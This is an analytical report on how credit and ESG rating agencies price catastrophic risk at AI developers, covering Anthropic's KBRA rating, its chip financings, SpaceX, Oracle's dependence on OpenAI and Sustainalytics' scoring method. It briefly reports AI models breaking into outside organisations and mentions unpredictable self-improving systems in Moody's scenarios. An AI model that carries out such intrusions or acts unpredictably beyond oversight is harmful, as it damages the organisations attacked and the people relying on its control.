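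This approach can make the safer of two borrowers look riskier. Suppose two companies each earn $5 billion a year. Accidents cost the first $100 million every year, while the second has a 0.1% yearly chance of an accident that costs $100 billion. The average cost is $100 million a year for both. The second company is the riskier borrower because it could not pay for its one disaster, whereas the first can easily pay for its accidents. Yet Moody's is more likely to count a record like the first company's.

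Moody's can act on governance concerns without predicting an accident. It regards concentrated voting control, such as Elon Musk's control of SpaceX, as a possible weakness because controlling owners may benefit at other people's expense and face less independent oversight. Moody's also considers whether executives' pay encourages excessive risks. An analyst could apply this test to a developer that rewards staff for releasing models quickly.

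ESG issues strongly affect few credit ratings. Environmental Finance's *Most transparent credit rating agency* cites research by Moody's that found a pronounced effect on 3% of the entities it rates and a discernible effect on 15% of those it has scored. These figures cover all ESG issues, from drought to corruption, so the share of ratings that depend on a possible catastrophe must be smaller.

### Fitch and KBRA

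Fitch's ESG relevance scores also run from 1 to 5, but they measure how much an issue affects the credit rating now. According to ACT Wiki's *ESG Relevance Score*, a 5 means the issue is clearly changing the current rating, while a 1 means it is irrelevant to both the company and its industry. A 3 means the issue has little or no effect, sometimes because the company manages it well.

According to Davis Polk's *Credit Ratings Agencies Increasing their Focus on ESG Risks*, Fitch uses the scores to explain a decision it has already made, not to judge whether a company behaves well. An investor therefore could not tell from a low score for a developer's product safety whether Fitch had studied the danger and found it small, or had left it out because it had no way to estimate it.

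KBRA gives no ESG scores and argues that mixing them with credit ratings confuses investors. In *ESG in Credit Ratings*, it explains that it considers an ESG factor only if it affects the risk of default now or may do so over the longer term. KBRA thus leaves room for distant risks without specifying how likely one must be. It also considers how well managers prepare for a risk, and describes checking whether a company's risk management framework is adequate. It names cybersecurity as one of the factors that most often matter. Good safety procedures could therefore count somewhat in a developer's favor even if KBRA had no estimate of the accidents they prevent.

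### What Moody's and S&P have written about AI

In September 2025 Moody's analysts Charleyne Biondi and Vincent Gusdorf published three scenarios for AI up to 2030, which are described in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Could Rewrite Rules of Business and Credit Markets, Moody's Says*. In the mildest, progress stalls after 2025 and companies use AI mostly as an assistant. In the most likely, which Moody's gave a 50% probability, AI systems run long tasks across whole departments with little supervision. The most extreme involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a broad range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Moody's put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 10%.

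Moody's called the consequences of AGI for economies and credit markets "too significant to ignore". It mentioned unpredictable behaviour by self-improving systems, the concentration of power in a few companies or countries, and cyberattacks that set off a chain of breakdowns. It also expected some companies and countries to become much more productive while others became obsolete, so the 10% is not an estimate of the chance of disaster.

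A rough calculation shows why Moody's might take the scenario seriously. If AGI would bankrupt one company in five (an invented figure), a 10% chance of AGI would add two percentage points to the average company's risk of default over about five years. In S&P's records, 1.09% of companies rated BBB default within five years. The added risk would raise that to 3.1%, slightly worse than the historical rate for BB+.

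Moody's could accept this calculation and still leave its ratings unchanged, because ratings are mainly meant to rank borrowers by risk. If AGI threatened every company equally, the five-year risk for an A-rated company would rise too, from 0.39% to 2.4%, but it would still be a safer borrower than the BBB company. AGI would affect the ranking more if it hurt some companies and helped others, and AI developers could be among those it helped. Even in the 50% scenario, Moody's thought value might move from the companies that use AI to the few that supply it.

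S&P published a narrower report on AI and cyberattacks on 26 May 2026. S&P wrote that AI had not changed what good security looks like but had changed "the speed and scale at which weaknesses are exposed", according to Cybersecurity Dive. An AI agent could combine several steps of an attack and shut down many systems after breaking in at a single point. S&P listed the ways such attacks can harm a borrower's finances: repairs, lost business, failures at suppliers, regulation, damage to reputation, and insurance that costs more or excludes AI.

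S&P was mainly concerned with the companies that attackers might hit. In the earlier hospital example, its analysis would apply most directly to the hospital and less to the developer whose model wrote the malicious code. But S&P also said the key factor is usually whether a company's AI governance "has operational authority or is merely advisory", which is a useful test for a developer. An analyst could ask whether the developer's safety staff can stop a release or only advise against it, and look for a case where they stopped one.

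Both reports were research, not rating decisions, and press coverage of them mentions no rating that either agency changed as a result. S&P's report is easier to apply to a rating because an analyst can check a company's security today. Moody's probabilities are also more than a year old, since it wrote its scenarios when the leading models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

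### Five disasters

The agencies' rating decisions after earlier disasters give some idea of how they apply their rules. The last row of the table includes an outlook, which is an agency's opinion on which way a rating may move over the next year or two.

| Company and disaster | Rating before | What the agency did | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP: Deepwater Horizon oil spill, April 2010 | S&P: AA | AA- and then A in June 2010 (3 notches in total) | Clean-up costs and legal claims of unknown size |
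| TEPCO: Fukushima nuclear accident, March 2011 | S&P: AA- | A+ in March 2011, BBB+ in April, B+ by the end of May (10 notches) | Cost of the accident, compensation, and a growing chance that banks would have to accept worse terms |
| PG&E: California wildfires, October 2017 and November 2018 | S&P: A- | BBB+ and BBB in the first half of 2018, BBB- in November, B in January 2019 (8 notches), then default | Liability for fires, and weakening political and regulatory support |
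| Boeing: 737 MAX crashes, October 2018 and March 2019 | S&P: A | A- by the end of 2019, BBB in March 2020, BBB- in April (4 notches) | Grounding of the aircraft and halt in production, then the pandemic |
| Equifax: data breach, disclosed September 2017 | Moody's: Baa1 | Rating unchanged; outlook cut from stable to negative in May 2019 | Cost of the breach and of better security |

All five companies were investment grade before their disasters, and S&P rated three of them A or higher. The rating of TEPCO, the utility that owned the Fukushima plant, fell furthest and fastest. An earthquake and tsunami cut power to the reactors' cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. TEPCO lost a large source of electricity and faced compensation claims from tens of thousands of people who had to leave their homes. Within three months S&P had cut its rating from one of the safest grades to well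 below investment grade.

In 2008, TEPCO's own staff calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, almost three times the height the plant was prepared for. The company asked for more research and did not build stronger defences. An analyst who relied on TEPCO's public reports could not have known about the calculation. Whether a risk is visible in S&P's sense depends partly on what the borrower chooses to disclose.

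Rating agencies can differ widely over the same facts, as they did after BP's oil spill. Fitch had rated BP AA+, one notch above S&P, but by mid-June 2010 it had cut the rating to BBB. S&P stopped at A, three notches higher. Oil was still flowing from the well, so nobody knew how much BP would have to pay. The spill eventually cost BP more than $65 billion, but the company sold assets, suspended its dividend and kept paying its lenders, so S&P's smaller cut looks more accurate.

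The California fires of October 2017 made PG&E's next disaster easier to anticipate, because they gave S&P evidence that such fires could happen and that PG&E might have to pay for them. Courts in California can hold a utility liable for a fire that its equipment starts, even if the utility was not negligent. S&P cut PG&E's credit rating by two notches in the first half of 2018. The Camp Fire started in November 2018 and killed 85 people. S&P's cuts were still far too small, because PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019.

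Boeing had more time before S&P cut its rating. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. S&P first cut the rating, by one notch, when Boeing was about to stop building the aircraft. It cut the rating by three more notches in March and April 2020, when airlines had almost stopped flying because of Covid-19. The total cut might have been smaller without the pandemic, so the case is weak evidence of how S&P would treat a product failure alone.

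Attackers stole data on about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit bureau, through a software flaw that the company had failed to fix. Moody's kept Equifax's rating at Baa1. In May 2019, twenty months after Equifax disclosed the theft, Moody's changed the outlook to negative because legal costs and security spending were reducing the company's cash. Newspapers reported that this was the first time Moody's had named a cyberattack as the reason for such a change.

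The size of the rating cuts depended more on how much the company would have to pay, how soon, and whether a government would help than on how many people died. Boeing had lost one notch by the end of 2019 after crashes that killed 346 people, while TEPCO lost ten after an accident in which nobody died of acute radiation exposure. By the same reasoning, an AI incident that killed hundreds of people might barely affect a developer's rating if the courts blamed someone else, but one that killed nobody could be ruinous if it led regulators to withdraw the developer's main product.

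Lenders fared better than the downgrades suggest. Of the five companies, only PG&E defaulted. BP, Boeing and Equifax kept paying their debts, and so did TEPCO, because the Japanese government provided money for compensation and then took control of the company. Judged as an opinion about repayment, TEPCO's AA- rating was less wrong than its later fall to B+ implies, although anyone who had to sell its bonds in 2011 took a large loss. A lender to an AI developer would have to judge whether a government would rescue the company, as Japan rescued TEPCO, or would prefer to close it.

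### What the cases can't prove

These five companies are on the list because each had a disaster. Many other companies ran nuclear reactors, drilled for oil at sea or stored personal data in the same years without a comparable one. If a rating agency ignored a hazard at one of those other companies and nothing happened, no downgrade or news story followed.

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 0.5% yearly chance of a ruinous accident. After ten years, about 49 will have had one. An agency that had ignored the hazard would look wrong about those 49, while one that had lowered all 1,000 ratings would look too cautious about the other 951, even if it had estimated the risk correctly. A fair test of the ratings would start with every company that faced a known hazard in a particular year and follow all of them, including those that had no accident.

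The ratings before the disasters are also hard to interpret. TEPCO's AA- might already have included a small deduction for the risk of a nuclear accident, and the company might have been rated AA without its reactors. Later records would help more, because in April 2020 S&P began labeling rating changes that involved ESG factors (S&P Global Ratings, 2024). Nearly all the cuts in the table came before then.

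### The agencies' defence

Moody's describes its ratings as opinions of relative credit risk. The ratings rank borrowers, and the agencies do not promise that a fixed share of companies in each grade will default. S&P likewise says it adjusts its ratings as events happen to keep borrowers ranked properly. On this view, an agency that cut TEPCO's rating a week after the tsunami was doing its job, because nobody could have known the date of the earthquake. Lowering ratings for every imaginable disaster would make them less useful for telling borrowers apart.

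The defence is convincing for a hazard that threatens all companies equally, such as human extinction, but weaker for one that only some companies face. An agency can know that a company with reactors has a risk that a water company lacks, even if it doesn't know when a reactor will fail.

Nuclear power offers a way to estimate how much this could matter. A common benchmark for older reactors is a chance of serious core damage of no more than one in 10,000 per reactor each year. TEPCO had 17 reactors. If each just met this benchmark, the chance of at least one such accident over ten years was 1 − 0.9999^170, or about 1.7%. If any such accident would ruin the owner, and the owner would otherwise default as often as an A-rated company (1.13% of the time over ten years), its total risk would be about 2.8%, which is worse than the historical 2.5% for BBB. An analyst could have done this calculation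 before 2011 without predicting the tsunami.

The agencies can reasonably reply that a damaged reactor does not always ruin its owner, and that they expected the Japanese government to support a utility that supplied Tokyo. Both points lower the risk to lenders, and the government did step in. But these are estimates of how likely a rescue is and how much an accident would cost, which weakens the claim that nobody can price such an event.

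The defence is stronger for AI developers. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a valve fails and work out the chance that several fail together. Nobody has comparable figures for the ways an advanced AI model could cause a catastrophe, and the models change every few months. An agency that put the yearly risk at 0.5% would have trouble explaining why it had not chosen 0.05% or 5%. It could still rank one developer below another because of weaker security, repeated incidents or a safety team without authority. To estimate the size of the risk, it may have to wait for evidence from smaller failures, as S&P did at PG&E, where the next disaster came only thirteen months after the first.

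## The credit ratings given to AI developers so far

In 2026 rating agencies gave first ratings to two AI developers, Anthropic and SpaceX, and S&P lowered Oracle's rating partly because Oracle depends on a third, OpenAI. The reported reasons concern cash, debt, competition and control, and none concerns harm caused by an AI model.

In the table, "absent" means that neither the press accounts nor the agency statements they quote mention AI safety. The agencies' full reports could still mention it.

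| Borrower or debt | Rating in 2026 | Reported reasons | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | KBRA, June: BB+ | Revenue, adjusted operating income and forecasts, with a risk score | Absent |
| Anthropic's first chip financing, senior debt | Investment grade | Broadcom's support | Absent |
| Anthropic's second chip financing, junior debt | KBRA: BB+; Morningstar DBRS: BB | Repayment depends on Anthropic's lease payments | Absent |
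| SpaceX | Moody's, June: Baa1 | For: rocket launches, Starlink. Against: cost of AI expansion, reliance on Starship, Musk's control | Absent; Moody's mentions ESG risks of data centres |
| SpaceX | Fitch, June: BBB+ | For: lead in launches, recurring revenue, large cash reserve. Against: Musk's control | Absent |
| SpaceX | S&P, June: BBB | For: launches and Starlink. Against: capital needs, weaker position in AI | Absent |
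| Oracle | S&P, July: BBB-, cut from BBB | Data centre spending, uncertain profits, dependence on OpenAI | Absent |
| Michigan data centre leased to Oracle | KBRA, May: BBB | Oracle's guarantee of the lease, construction risk | Absent |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | AIR Platforms, October: Anthropic investment grade, OpenAI below it | Not reported | Not reported |

AIR Platforms is a start-up that uses AI to produce credit ratings. Forbes Türkiye's *Yapay zeka destekli girişimden OpenAI ve Anthropic'e kredi notu* (2026) describes the start-up's ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic. These ratings do not count for the main bond indexes or for Anthropic's bank loan.

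### KBRA's rating of Anthropic

KBRA gave Anthropic a BB+ in June 2026, but the rating stayed private until the Financial Times obtained the documents in October. KBRA describes a BB borrower as low quality, with a moderate risk of credit loss, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026).

Anthropic was still a private company and showed KBRA only part of its finances. KBRA received figures for revenue and adjusted operating income, the annualised rate of revenue in the first quarter, and Anthropic's forecast for the second quarter. It did not receive free cash flow, which is the cash left after running costs and investment, or EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax and the falling value of assets. Lenders normally compare these two figures with a company's debts. KBRA estimated both figures and used a risk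 score in place of a full financial model.

A full model forecasts revenue, costs and debt payments year by year. An analyst can then remove three months of sales, for example, and see whether the borrower could still pay. A risk score usually combines the borrower's grades on a list of characteristics. KBRA has not published the list it used for Anthropic, which may have included safety. But a lender could not tell from such a score how long Anthropic could keep paying its debts if a government banned its main model.

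The missing information could have moved the rating in either direction. *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic took in $11.5 billion in second-quarter revenue, above its forecast of $10.9 billion. But Anthropic might also issue up to $42 billion in convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares, to pay for leasing chips, and KBRA did not see the detailed terms. That amount is almost ten times the $4.4 billion of debt for which KBRA produced the rating.

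Press accounts differ on the outlook. 许 gives it as stable, while CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating as Wall Street Prepares $60 Billion* gives it as positive, which would mean KBRA was considering an upgrade to investment grade. The June outlook was more likely stable, because a later article, CoinGape's *Blackstone Warns Anthropic Could Receive High Junk Credit Rating Following IPO*, attaches the positive outlook to the junior debt in a second financing, which Anthropic's partners arranged in October. The first CoinGape article probably assigned the newer outlook to the older rating. If so, KBRA became more optimistic about Anthropic between June and October, a period that included the news that Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations.

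### The chip financings, and what junior lenders are paid for

The $4.4 billion was part of a $35 billion deal called Big Sky, which let Anthropic use chips without buying them. Apollo, an investment firm, set up a separate company that borrowed the money, bought the chips and leased them to Anthropic. Anthropic's lease payments are meant to repay the lenders. Broadcom, which makes the chips, agreed to cover interest on the two senior portions of the debt if Anthropic's payments fell short, according to The Paypers, but the junior lenders have no such protection.

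Bankers call this kind of support credit enhancement, and Semafor compares it to parents co-signing the lease on a first apartment. The senior lenders could accept 5.75% interest because they mainly have to judge Broadcom's creditworthiness, while the junior lenders, who have to judge Anthropic's, receive about 8.5%. On $4.4 billion, the difference of 2.75 percentage points costs about $121 million a year.

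The $121 million gap has to compensate junior lenders for more than any danger from Anthropic's technology. They are repaid after senior lenders and would be left with used chips that lose value quickly. They also hold private debt that is hard to sell, from a young company that had shown them few financial accounts.

If a ruinous incident had the 0.5% yearly chance invented earlier, and the junior lenders recovered nothing, their expected loss would be $22 million a year, less than a fifth of the gap. Lenders could therefore have accepted 8.5% whether they believed in that risk or had never thought about it. The 5.75% on the senior debt does not entirely exclude AI safety risk either, because a government that restricted advanced AI after a disaster would also hurt Broadcom's sales.

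The second deal, North Star, was announced on 26 October and is worth $63 billion. Broadcom supports about $42 billion of senior debt by promising to absorb falls in the equipment's value. Another $18 billion is junior debt. CoinGape reports that funds managed by the investment firm Blackstone put $9 billion into the junior debt and earn more than 10%. Junior debt has grown from about 13% of the first deal to 29% of the second, and more of the money depends directly on Anthropic.

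Compared with 8.5%, the higher yield adds at least $270 million a year to the cost of borrowing $18 billion. Between the two deals, the public learned of the summer's break-ins, so fear of further incidents might explain some of the increase. The size of the second deal is an equally good explanation, since Blackstone had to find buyers for four times as much junior debt. Investors had also become more cautious about AI borrowing in general.

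Google has also guaranteed four of Anthropic's data centre leases and the related electricity contracts, but only to the minimum extent that lenders required, according to Quartz (2026). In return, Google expects to receive about 20% of the data centre and power project. The guarantee gives Google good reason to ask about Anthropic's safeguards, because Google would have to pay if an incident stopped Anthropic from paying.

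KBRA's *AI Compute Infrastructure* describes how the agency analyses this kind of debt. The factors it lists are contracted revenue, the cost of power, how soon the hardware will need replacing, dependence on a few customers, and whether another operator could take over. Its public summary does not mention harm caused by models, though a ban on a model could affect KBRA's analysis through contracted revenue.

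### SpaceX

Moody's, Fitch and S&P published their first ratings of SpaceX on 18 June, six days after its shares began trading. Moody's gave it Baa1, equivalent to Fitch's BBB+, and S&P gave it BBB. All three outlooks were stable, according to CNA's *SpaceX gets investment-grade ratings with stable outlook from top agencies*.

SpaceX's credit ratings rest mainly on its rocket and satellite businesses. It is the largest launch company in the world and an important supplier to the US government, and its Starlink internet service had 12 million subscribers in June. Fitch called the barriers facing new launch companies "functionally insurmountable within the rating horizon" (quoted in Cloonan, *SpaceX’s strength in space, connectivity supports initial credit ratings, firms say*). S&P was less impressed by the AI business, which includes xAI, citing huge investment needs, well-funded competitors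 and no clear way to make money.

SpaceX's finances are unusual for an investment-grade borrower. S&P expects it to spend more cash than it earns until 2030, and its net debt to rise from almost nothing to $132 billion in 2028. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that Naveen Sarma, S&P's lead analyst for SpaceX, called the committee that set the rating one of the more interesting of his 20 years there. Moody's had given Nvidia the same Baa1 rating almost a decade earlier, when the chipmaker had been public for 16 years and had more than $1 billion of free cash flow.

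Some bond investors thought the agencies had been generous to SpaceX. Sal Naro of Coherence Credit Strategies said they were giving the company "a lot of leeway" for things that had not happened yet. Agencies that accept revenue forecasts on this scale will find it harder to explain why they cannot consider a future accident. They could answer that SpaceX already has contracts and paying subscribers, whereas nobody has data on AI catastrophes.

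Moody's mentioned "heightened operational, regulatory, and ESG risks", but it linked them to data centres and the power plants that SpaceX builds beside them. That description would fit pollution from a gas turbine better than a chatbot that helps someone make a weapon. *SpaceX lands investment-grade credit ratings as shares tumble from record high* (Mealha, 2026) covers the same Moody's report in some detail but omits the ESG sentence, so someone who read only that article would have concluded that Moody's had not raised ESG risks in connection with AI. The agencies' full reports could likewise contain a sentence on xAI's models that no journalist reported.

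xAI had already given the agencies something to consider. In January 2026, regulators in several countries opened investigations after users of its chatbot, Grok, made sexualised images of real people. Even so, the agencies could reasonably leave such a case out. Fitch put SpaceX's available cash and credit at more than $90 billion, so a $1 billion fine would use up about 1% of it. A larger harm could matter more, but the launch and satellite businesses would probably continue to earn money if a government shut down Grok.

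All three agencies also named Elon Musk's control of the company as a weakness, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Dips On Profit-Taking Despite Investment-Grade Ratings*. Moody's added that SpaceX relies heavily on him. Musk's control is the reported concern most closely related to AI safety, because a board that cannot overrule him could not stop him from releasing a dangerous model. The agencies don't make that connection in the quoted passages.

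SpaceX's investment-grade rating has helped it borrow large sums. In June it sold $25 billion of bonds, at interest rates from 5.35% for five years to 6.65% for thirty, according to Davis Polk's *SpaceX $25 billion inaugural senior notes offering*. In October Musk announced another $40 billion of debt to buy AI chips and cited the rating as one reason SpaceX could raise the money, according to MarketWatch's *Musk says SpaceX landed a $40 billion debt deal* (2026). SpaceX can therefore use the creditworthiness of its rocket and satellite businesses to fund its expansion in AI, which Anthropic and OpenAI cannot do.

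### Oracle, and the risk of depending on OpenAI

S&P's decision on Oracle is the best evidence so far of how an AI developer's troubles can affect another company's rating. Oracle sells database software and rents out computing power, but does not develop frontier models.

In September 2025, Moody's warned about the risk in Oracle's $300 billion of new AI contracts but left its rating unchanged, according to Reuters' *Moody's flags risk in Oracle's $300 billion of recently signed AI contracts* (2025). On 9 July 2026, S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, with a stable outlook.

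Oracle planned to invest up to $95 billion in its 2027 financial year, compared with S&P's earlier estimate of $60 billion. Renting out computing power supplied 27% of Oracle's revenue in the 2026 financial year, and S&P expected that share to reach almost 60% by 2028, according to PPC Land (2026). Oracle would then rely less on business software, where customers tend to renew their contracts. Oracle also had $129.5 billion of debt, about 4.3 times its EBITDA, and had signed roughly $260 billion of data centre leases, according to Euronext (2026).

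S&P called OpenAI a "key credit risk" for Oracle, The Decoder reports. OpenAI accounts for roughly half of the $638 billion of work that customers have contracted from Oracle. If OpenAI collapsed, Oracle would be left with data centres it might not be able to fill, and would still owe rent on many of them.

S&P is reportedly concerned that OpenAI might be unable to pay, for whatever reason. A safety failure could be the cause if, for example, a government stopped OpenAI from selling its models after a serious incident. Oracle could then lose its largest customer. A price war that ruined OpenAI would hurt Oracle in the same way, and S&P did not need to decide which was more likely.

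The cut has consequences outside the bond market. A few weeks before the cut, Oracle sued Wisconsin's utility regulator over new credit requirements for data centre operators, according to Milwaukee NNS. Such rules protect a utility's other customers, who might otherwise have to pay for power lines to an unused data centre if an AI developer failed.

Debt that depends on Oracle can also lose value. In May KBRA (2026) gave a BBB rating to $14 billion of notes for a Michigan data centre. The only tenant is an Oracle subsidiary, and Oracle guarantees its rent. S&P now rates Oracle one notch below BBB. The two agencies may just disagree, but noteholders have less reason than in May to be sure the rent will be paid.

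According to S&P, Amazon, Google and Microsoft are in a stronger position because they have larger reserves and could use spare data centres for their own work. S&P still thought OpenAI's failure would seriously damage their balance sheets. ThinkAdvisor reports that Moody's has modelled a 40% fall in the value of AI companies and expects only a limited effect on the credit of Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, because their businesses are diversified. The two companies might even buy AI start-ups cheaply.

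At the start of 2026, S&P rated Microsoft AAA, Alphabet AA+ and Meta AA-. These ratings are far above Anthropic's. Advertising revenue would help Alphabet and Meta pay for a costly AI incident, but their higher ratings are not evidence that they build safer models.

### Why investors expect a junk rating for Anthropic

Blackstone had expected Anthropic to receive an investment-grade rating after its listing. In late October it told investors that a junk rating was possible, according to EconoTimes' *FT* (2026). In November large bond fund managers told the Wall Street Journal that they expected Moody's, S&P and Fitch to rate Anthropic in the BB range, one or two notches below investment grade.

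Their main reason was Anthropic's spending commitments. An updated version of its share offering document put these at $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion in November, nearly all for data centres, electricity and computing power. "Any Anthropic debt deal is going to be viewed with a suspicious eye," said Craig Manchuck of Osterweis Capital Management, quoted in Hindustan Times (2026).

About $447.5 billion, roughly half the money, falls due through 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. That is a longer schedule than the couple of years Manchuck described. Payments through 2030 average about $110 billion a year, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. The company can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing or raises more money.

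Leases that Anthropic had signed but not yet started rose from about $50 billion at the end of 2025 to $321 billion six months later, according to The Business Times. Its recorded debt in June was only $6.2 billion, all of it convertible notes held by Amazon. The company's own filing is better evidence of its debt than press accounts from mid-October, which said it had none. Anthropic can borrow another $77 billion through similar notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google.

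These suppliers are why some investors worry about circular financing. Broadcom supports loans that pay for Broadcom's chips, which Anthropic rents, and Google has guaranteed leases for a company that buys Google's chips. If Anthropic's sales fell, its suppliers could lose a customer and have to honour their guarantees at the same time, which would leave them less able to help Anthropic when it needed support.

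Investors also mentioned Anthropic's losses, its short history and its dependence on one kind of product. Computing and infrastructure costs were about 58% of revenue in the third quarter. None of the reported reasons was a safety failure, though investors had just read a prospectus that warned of catastrophe.

Yet the spending commitments would make a safety failure much more dangerous for lenders. Suppose a government stopped all of Anthropic's sales for three months. The company would lose about $17 billion of revenue and still owe roughly the same amount for that quarter's purchases and leases. It could survive on its reserves, which were about $240 billion after the share sale. But suppose sales then returned to only half their former level and stayed there. Revenue would be $34 billion a year, and the company would have to pay the other $76 billion of its average yearly commitments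 from reserves. The reserves would last a little over three years, even without counting salaries or other costs. A lender therefore has to consider how long customers would stay away as well as how bad the incident was.

The pessimism could prove wrong. The Wall Street Journal noted that bond investors were similarly sceptical of the carmaker Tesla in 2018, shortly before its earnings rose sharply. Anthropic has also begun to buy some of its own computing hardware, which would give lenders something to claim if it defaulted. Dario Amodei has said he hopes for an investment-grade rating.

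### The ratings still to come

Investors were still waiting in late November for Moody's, S&P and Fitch to publish ratings of Anthropic, and OpenAI had no ratings from the main agencies at the start of December. The agencies may already have private views of AI developers. A day before SpaceX's listing, Bloomberg (2026) reported that all three had SpaceX at investment grade, although S&P said it had not issued a rating and Fitch said it had not published one. CoinGape reports that Blackstone based a warning about Anthropic on guidance from the large agencies.

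Anthropic's bank loan makes these decisions more important. The five-year, $15 billion credit facility replaced one of about $3 billion. Two investment-grade ratings would release the banks' guarantees and collateral, but KBRA's opinion doesn't count towards the two. Bloomberg's bond index uses the middle rating, so inclusion would also require two investment-grade ratings if all three large agencies rated the company. With ratings from all three, Anthropic could meet both requirements even if one agency rated it below investment grade.

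The loan's interest margin also falls over the four notches from BBB- to A. If the steps are equal, each notch saves Anthropic about $19 million a year on a fully drawn loan, so a one-notch downgrade for weak safety practices would cost the company little. A downgrade from BBB- to BB+ would cost much more, because the banks would keep their collateral and Anthropic would have to borrow in the junk market. Raising $100 billion there would mean selling debt equal to about 6% of the US junk market, compared with just over 1% of the investment-grade market.

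None of the reported terms depends directly on safety, so a failed safety test would change the interest rate only if it also changed the rating. The press has not reported whether the banks would get their collateral back if Anthropic received an investment-grade rating and then lost it after an incident.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's bankers want at least BBB-, Oracle's current grade. 鲍 (2026) points out in *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级* that Oracle made more than $20 billion of operating profit in its last financial year, while the two AI developers were losing money. The banks that pressed the agencies in September included Morgan Stanley, which also leads the group lending to Anthropic. An investment-grade rating would weaken the protection on Morgan Stanley's loan, but could bring it fees from much larger bond sales.

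GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* warns that the agencies will be under pressure to replace free cash flow and debt ratios with new measures that make AI companies look better. It compares this to the situation before 2008, when the agencies gave high ratings to mortgage debt that later collapsed. It also asks how they will apply their ESG standards to AI companies, citing fossil fuels and job losses as concerns. Even this critical article does not discuss how the agencies will assess the risk that the models themselves cause serious harm.

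## How ESG ratings score AI developers

In November 2026 Morningstar Sustainalytics gave Anthropic a "High" ESG risk rating and named the governance of its AI products as one of three main reasons. By contrast, the credit agencies' reported reasons for their ratings of AI developers did not include harm caused by a model. The ESG rating could affect who buys Anthropic's shares. The company warns in its prospectus that some investors may not invest if they find its ESG policies inadequate (Raimonde, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*).

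An ESG rating combines AI safety with data protection, carbon emissions, board structure and dozens of other issues. How much a possible catastrophe can affect the rating depends on how the agency calculates it.

### How Sustainalytics calculates a score

Sustainalytics tries to measure how much of a company's enterprise value, roughly the value of its shares plus its net debt, is at risk from ESG factors, so it uses the financial test of materiality. Its *ESG Risk Ratings* (2024) explains the calculation.

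Analysts first assess a company's exposure to ESG issues. From a list of 22, such as human capital or data privacy and cybersecurity, they choose the issues that matter in the company's subindustry. They score the subindustry's exposure to each issue from 2 (low) to 10 (high), then multiply the score by a "beta" that adjusts it for the company. A beta of 1 means the company has average exposure for its subindustry, and a beta of 2 means it has twice the average. Betas above 2 are very rare.

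The analysts then estimate how much of the risk a company could manage. For example, even a well-managed airline cannot fly today's large jets without emitting carbon. Sustainalytics sets this manageable share between 30% and 100% for each issue in each subindustry.

Finally, the company gets a management score from 0 to 100 for its policies, systems, certificates and results. Sustainalytics reads the score as the percentage of manageable risk that the company actually manages. Whatever remains is unmanaged risk:

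Unmanaged risk = exposure − (exposure × manageable share × management score)

The table shows Sustainalytics' own example for one issue, and an invented example for a whole company.

| Step | One issue | Whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 6 × beta of 1.35 = 8.1 | 50 |
| Manageable share | 90%, or 7.3 points | 90%, or 45 points |
| Management score | 31.9% | 60% |
| Managed risk | 2.3 | 27 |
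| Unmanaged risk | 5.8 | 23 |

Of the invented company's 23 points, 5 are for risk that no company could manage and 18 are for risk that it could manage but does not. In practice, Sustainalytics does this calculation separately for each issue and adds up the results. A total below 10 is negligible risk, 10 to 20 is low, 20 to 30 is medium, 30 to 40 is high, and 40 or more is severe, so a score of 23 is medium. The bands are the same for every industry, so an investor can compare an AI developer directly with a bank or an oil company.

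Sustainalytics' analysts assess 70 to 90 management indicators for a large company, according to its *Information Center for Issuers* (2025). For example, a company gets 100 points for a very strong environmental policy, 50 for an adequate one, and 0 if the analysts can't find a policy. They work mainly from public information, so a company with good safeguards may score badly if it doesn't describe them publicly. Sustainalytics has revised the rating since it published this description, and its *ESG Risk Rating* lists updates in July and September 2025.

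### A catastrophe inside one issue

Most harm from an AI model would come under product governance, the issue that covers product safety. Suppose product governance accounts for 10 of the invented company's 50 points of exposure. If 90% of that risk is manageable and the company manages 60% of the manageable part, the remaining 4.6 points count toward its total of 23.

The company then dismisses its safety staff and cancels all its safeguards, so its management score for product governance falls to zero. The issue now contributes its full 10 points, which raises the total to 28.4, still within the medium-risk category.

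| What changes | Total score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0 | Medium |
| Product governance management falls from 60 to 0 | 28.4 | Medium |
| The same, but management of all other issues rises from 60 to 75 | 23.0 | Medium |
| Manageable share of product governance is 30% instead of 90% | 26.6 | Medium |
| Exposure to product governance doubles to 20 | 27.6 | Medium |
| Exposure doubles and product governance management falls to 0 | 38.4 | High |

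The third row shows the main weakness of adding up scores for separate issues. The company could abandon AI safety and keep its total score by improving its policies on staff, carbon and bribery. Such a trade is reasonable for ordinary risks, because a company that faces more product lawsuits but fewer environmental fines may lose about the same amount of money. But better policies on other issues can't make up for a catastrophe that ruins the company.

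The formula also has no separate terms for probability or the size of a loss. Analysts can give a dangerous industry a high exposure score, but the maximum is 10 before they apply the beta. A subindustry already at 10 would stay there even if the worst plausible accident became ten times as likely. Sustainalytics warns that its risk bands do not predict financial losses, effects on share prices, or the timing of either, so an investor cannot convert a high rating into a discount on the share price.

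Sustainalytics designed the score to compare thousands of companies on many issues, and no such score could replace a study of one developer's worst case. Its analysts can raise a company's beta when the standard model leaves something out, but they must give their reasons in writing.

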